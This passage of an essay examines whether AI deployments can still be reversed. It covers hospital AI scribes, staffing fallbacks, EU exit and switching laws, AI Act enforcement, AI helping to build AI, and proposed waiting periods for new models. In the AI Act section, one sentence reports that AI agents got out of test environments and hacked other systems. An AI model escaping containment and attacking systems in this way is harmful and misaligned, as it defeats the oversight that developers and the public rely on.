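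The extra work would not stop doctors from going back to writing their own notes either. The study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who had scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation a day, or about 10 per cent, and let clinicians see one more patient every two weeks. Time spent on records outside working hours did not differ significantly. At four of the five institutions, clinicians had chosen to have a scribe, so the average doctor might save less. If a scribe fails for a day, doctors lose roughly 16 minutes, which is inconvenient but not an emergency.

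Doctors' resistance to giving up a tool is a clearer sign that its deployment is becoming hard to reverse. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to none. Both products improved doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire, according to the review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. MedCity News (2026) reports that several clinicians told the Cleveland Clinic they would keep working full time or retire later because of the tool, and that an executive there expects doctors to start demanding it from employers. In the survey for *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, 57.4 per cent of respondents said they were less likely to leave their organisation. That was about 120 of the 947 people the survey reached, and those who liked the tool may have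 been more likely to answer.

If a hospital withdrew its AI scribes, even a few resignations could cost it more than the lost revenue. The study of five institutions put the extra revenue from scribes at 167 dollars a month per clinician, or about 2 million dollars a year for a hospital with 1,000 clinicians. If replacing a doctor costs 250,000 dollars (an assumption), eight resignations would cost as much as losing that revenue for a year.

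Other doctors have stopped using scribes on their own initiative. The survey in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* included 240 general practitioners who used a scribe and 136 who had stopped, so more than a third of those who had tried one no longer used it. Respondents named 34 products, which suggests that switching is easy in Britain. The American market is more concentrated. In hospitals whose record system comes from Epic, the market leader, three products made up over 80 per cent of installations by June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026).

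American hospitals can still change products, at least when their contracts end. Richwine and colleagues found that 85 per cent of hospitals with generative AI got some of it from independent suppliers, and they note that scribes need less information from the record system than predictive tools do. The Veterans Affairs contract covers several suppliers, and each medical centre places its own orders. The Cleveland Clinic, by contrast, tested five products for six months and then signed an exclusive five-year agreement with one company (Fierce Healthcare, *Cleveland Clinic rolls out Ambience's AI for doctors after testing scribe technologies*, 2025). Hospitals have also dropped other AI tools without much trouble. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Baptist Health South Florida abandoned an AI guide for patients. Fewer than 100 people a month used it, and it mostly sent them to urgent or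 emergency care when better options existed.

Higher billing could make AI scribes hard to give up. UCSF, the University of California's health campus in San Francisco, found that doctors with scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units (the points that determine doctors' fees) a week, and that insurers rejected no larger share of their claims. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that Trilliant Health found visits shifting towards more expensive billing codes at six large hospitals and health systems that had adopted scribes. The shift could have other causes, and fuller notes may just record work that doctors used to leave out. Insurers suspect otherwise, and Axios reports that some are cutting payments.

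Such cuts could make scribes hard to give up, even if no rule mentioned AI. Suppose every hospital bills 100 dollars for a visit, scribes raise that to 105, and insurers respond by cutting all payments by 5 per cent. A hospital with scribes would again get about 100 dollars, while one without them would get 95. Any hospital that then dropped its scribes would earn less than before it adopted them, and the median operating margin of the Epic hospitals with scribes was only 0.9 per cent.

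Patients have little say in any of this. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study that found at least one error in 70 per cent of draft notes, and another in which 26.3 per cent of the key clinical details were missing or wrong. Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, so final notes should contain fewer mistakes, but a patient may never learn of one that the doctor missed. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, wants rules on privacy and control of the recordings before hospitals require AI scribes.

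As of 5 December 2026, AI note-taking in American hospitals is not locked in. A hospital could restrict it within days, and could withdraw it if it accepted some lost time, some lost revenue and a dispute with its doctors. The practice will probably stay reversible for another two or three years, though that is a guess. It would become hard to reverse sooner if insurers set their fees assuming that every hospital has an AI scribe, or if most young doctors had never written a full day's notes themselves.

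## Measures that keep reversal possible, and when they must be taken

A hospital could preserve its doctors' ability to write their own notes by asking each of them to write a few without AI every week. If it waits ten years, it may have to teach the skill from scratch. Measures that keep reversal affordable cost least before launch. They cost money every month while use is growing, and the cheap ones no longer work once a deployment is locked in.

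### Before launch

If a trial has an end date, the system stops unless somebody shows that it has worked, whereas without one it stays until somebody argues for removing it. The Stanford clinic dropped its colonoscopy software after a three-month trial. A trial takes up staff time to measure the results, and the organisation gives up whatever it would have saved by introducing the system everywhere at once. The organisation should write down beforehand what result would count as failure, because by the last week some people will have come to like the tool.

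A named owner is one person who has the authority to switch the system off and must justify keeping it every few months. This takes a few hours of a manager's time. Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt, which may be one reason it survived so much criticism, though the promised savings were probably a bigger reason.

An office can also test whether it can go back by doing one ordinary day's work with the new system switched off, following its emergency procedure and timing the result. The office gives up about a day of the expected savings, but the test can reveal faults that don't show up in a written plan. A rehearsal on a large group of servers before the December 2024 outage might have shown OpenAI that it could not remove its new software once the control plane had failed.

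### While use is growing

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An operator that has adopted AI in this way can still run the old and new methods side by side.

A call centre could send a random tenth of its calls to people. If the AI has taken over the work of 100 agents, this costs up to ten salaries, or 400,000 a year at 40,000 each. The ten agents stay in practice, and because calls are assigned at random, any difference in refunds and repeat calls between the two groups measures the harm the AI does. Klarna's satisfaction scores could not measure this while its bot was getting the simple questions. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that part-time practice may not fully preserve a skill.

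The size of the remaining team determines how fast the old method can return. If each experienced agent can train three newcomers a month, ten agents can rebuild a team of 100 in three months. Two agents would need more than 16 months. A minimum staffing rule therefore has to be based on how long the organisation could manage without a full team.

Paying for such a team is like buying an option, the right to do something later at a known price. The call centre with the AI voice system saves 2 million a year in wages. Suppose its managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the system also does harm costing 3 million a year, and they will know after one year whether it does. If they have kept a small trained team, going back will cost 1 million. If they have let everyone go, it will cost 4 million.

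| If the harm turns out to be real (millions) | Managers look two years ahead | Managers look five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going back, before its cost | 2 | 5 |
| Net gain without the team | 0 (they don't go back) | 1 |
| Net gain with the team | 1 | 4 |
| Extra gain from having the team | 1 | 3 |
| Extra gain × 30% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The last row shows the most the managers should pay to keep the team for that year. If the team costs 0.5 million more than the calls it handles are worth, keeping it is worthwhile on the five-year view but not on the two-year view. If the harm turns out not to be real, they will have spent the money for nothing, as people do with fire insurance in most years.

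The option loses value if nobody is watching for the harm. If the managers would notice the harm only half the time, both figures in the last row halve. The option is worth nothing to managers whose customers bear two thirds of the harm, because they would not go back even if doing so cost nothing. Only a rule or a regulator will then keep the team in place.

Exit drills take little working time. An office that switches its AI off for half a day every quarter loses less than 1 per cent of its working year, even if it gets nothing done in those hours. Airline pilots already spend a larger share of their working year in simulator sessions.

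An organisation can keep its work portable to another supplier by storing its prompts, past results and a set of test questions in its own files, and trying them on a second model every few months. The Pentagon's developers, who had built agents that worked only with Claude, had to rebuild them under a deadline.

### After a deployment has hardened

By this stage the operator usually doesn't want to change, so someone else has to act, and the available measures are slow. Opt-outs, like the one Britain has ordered Google to offer publishers, help little if those who leave lose readers to those who stay. Forced sharing of click data costs Google little money, and each competitor must still build a search engine that people want to use. Adding a competitor can take years, as it did with VantageScore 4.0.

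None of these measures gives the task back to people. Opt-outs restrict the AI, and the others help one AI or score to replace another. These measures can also increase dependence on AI as a whole, as when the Pentagon added several models while it removed one. They are still worth having where the fallback no longer exists, since the alternative is to change nothing.

### Exit and switching laws

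Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing their technology suppliers. Article 28, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires an exit strategy for each outside computing service that supports a critical or important function, in case the supplier fails or its service gets worse. A bank must test the plan, identify alternatives and be able to leave without interrupting its own business. It must also be able to end the contract if, for example, the arrangement stops the authorities from supervising the bank properly.

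An AI model that a bank rents to detect payment fraud probably falls under these rules. But the bank may name another AI supplier as its alternative, so the law protects its ability to replace the model but does not require it to keep staff who could investigate payments without a model. The exit rules also don't cover a model the bank built and runs itself.

The EU's Data Act addresses the barriers to switching that suppliers impose. Customers of most online software and computing services can now leave with no more than two months' notice, whatever their contract says (DLA Piper, 2025). This right also covers contracts signed before the rules began to apply on 12 September 2025. From 12 January 2027, Article 29 bans charges for switching, and until then it limits them to what the switch costs the supplier (Prighter, *Chapter 6*). Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025) reported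 that large technology companies were scrapping their fees for moving data sixteen months before the ban.

The ban has exceptions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *the digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025). A supplier may impose a proportionate penalty on a customer who leaves a one-year contract after six months. It may also charge for data transfers when a customer uses two suppliers in parallel, so under the Act customers still bear part of the cost of keeping a second supplier ready.

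A firm might pay 10,000 euros a month for an AI writing service and give notice halfway through a one-year contract. It would then pay up to 20,000 euros for the notice period and perhaps a penalty for part of the remaining four months. From January 2027 it can move its files free of charge. Two employees might then spend a month rewriting prompts and checking the new model's work, which may cost another 12,000 euros that no law on switching charges can remove.

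US guidance applies to the government's own purchases. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to avoid depending on one AI supplier. Each agency's contracts should protect its rights to its data and let it move data and models elsewhere. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it did not cover Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

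### The AI Act's power over models

A regulator can also act on the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, tell the provider to reduce a risk and, if that fails, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

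The Commission has so far only asked companies questions. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

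The Commission's power to withdraw a model is probably also practical for only a limited time. Withdrawing a model that thousands of European firms rely on would put all of them in the Pentagon's position, and most would have less help in rebuilding their tools. The Commission would have to weigh that disruption against the danger. An order in the model's first weeks on the market would cause much less disruption, but the Commission would also know less about the danger, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

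### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies use their models to write and test the code for the next ones. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Others reserve the term for AI that does this without human guidance, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says is not yet possible but could be soon.

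Google DeepMind measures how much human direction its AI needs when writing code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes as of September, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge a change counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

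The figure counts instructions and does not measure how carefully anyone read the result. A change made from one instruction counts as autonomous even if the engineer then studies every line, but a change sent back four times does not, even if the engineer approves the fifth version without looking. Still, someone who steers a change through several rounds usually learns what it does along the way, while a reviewer who sees only the finished change has to work that out from scratch.

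Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes a day and people steer 880 of them. If a reviewer can properly check ten unfamiliar changes a day, 12 reviewers can handle the other 120. Later the lab merges 3,000 a day and people steer 40 per cent of them. That is 1,200 changes, more than before, but it leaves 1,800 that nobody has followed, which would take 180 reviewers to check. A falling share therefore matters most when the total is growing. As with staff who override an AI less often, a falling share may only mean that the AI makes fewer mistakes, and checking a random sample would show whether it does. The lab needs to do this while it still has engineers who know the code well enough.

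This use of AI already shows some of the signs of hardening. Once AI does most of the writing, people could not produce the same volume by hand, and people outside the labs whom a badly controlled model might harm have no say in how the labs build it. But no outside rule or contract requires a lab to use AI in its research, and the fallback is in daily use because the labs still need people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written on open-ended questions. As long as AI can't do that part of the work, the labs will keep researchers for their own reasons. After that, keeping them would be an extra cost, like the call centre's spare team, and a lab's rivals could spend that money on computers instead.

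### Waiting periods for new models

Amodei wants the law to slow this loop down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks and submit their models to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the labs with the same access as employees, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

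The wait is like the trial period before other deployments, because the lab can test the new model before its own research comes to depend on it. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days to competition and investor pressure.

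*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead that delays by six weeks loses half of that lead, unless all its competitors delay by six weeks too. The benefit of a safer model goes to everybody, including the competitors who did not wait. A firm in this position will wait for less time than it thinks wise, just as a firm will keep a bad voice system when its customers bear most of the harm.

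Amodei argues that companies can overcome some of this by setting an example. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become more interested in that practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade companies to give up months of lead. Anthropic's choice of 14 days is evidence for that.

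Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts how AI will develop, to estimate the effect of the proposal. They estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a lab keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures rely on one forecast of something that has never happened, but the reason for the small delay doesn't depend on that forecast. The figures also leave out what testers might find during the wait. Like the call centre's spare team, a waiting period is worthwhile only if people use it to look for problems and can act on what they find.

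Some critics think the plan is much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then total at most 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it, because a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes the others race.

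Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to the November plan, which appeared as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. In September Sacks had argued that companies need no permission from Washington to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Unlike Sacks, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation and doubts that the industry should police itself, but he also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

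Sacks is right that any lab may stop when it likes, but he overlooks why a lab would rather not stop alone. The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Assessments and audits cost about the same for small and large companies, so they burden small companies more. A waiting period for models much stronger than earlier ones mostly binds whoever is in front. Amodei also wants states to be free to exceed federal requirements and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, which would be odd requests from a firm seeking protection. Lawmakers could further reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers from the fixed costs and letting someone other than the labs choose the evaluators.

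### The case against acting early

Rules can also become locked in, as the requirement to use Classic FICO did. If Congress wrote a 60-day wait into law and it proved too short, or pointless, changing it would take another act of Congress. By then, the evaluators, lawyers and companies that had organised their work around the wait would have reasons to keep it.

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they worry that protecting the status quo will become a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving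 cars that are safer than human drivers. They want resilience, society's capacity to cope when something goes wrong, to become central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected defence.

If organisations adopt AI slowly, most of them have longer to act than the speed of new model releases suggests. Evidence from earlier deployments is mixed: American hospitals took up AI scribes quickly, while the mortgage market was slow to give up an old credit score. Slow institutions give people time to prepare before a system arrives, but they also take a long time to remove one.

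Much of this disagreement disappears at the level of a single organisation. Trained staff, exit drills and portable data help if an AI fails, its supplier goes bankrupt or a court bans it, so an organisation can adopt these measures without first agreeing on a forecast. But keeping a fallback for every task would use up much of what AI saves, so the organisation has to limit fallbacks to the tasks where an outage would do the most harm.

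Waiting periods and powers to block training are harder to justify without a forecast, because they have large downsides if the danger is small. A legislature could set them to expire after two or three years unless lawmakers renewed them on newer evidence. The drawback is that companies would know when to lobby, and a useful rule could lapse because a divided legislature failed to vote in time.
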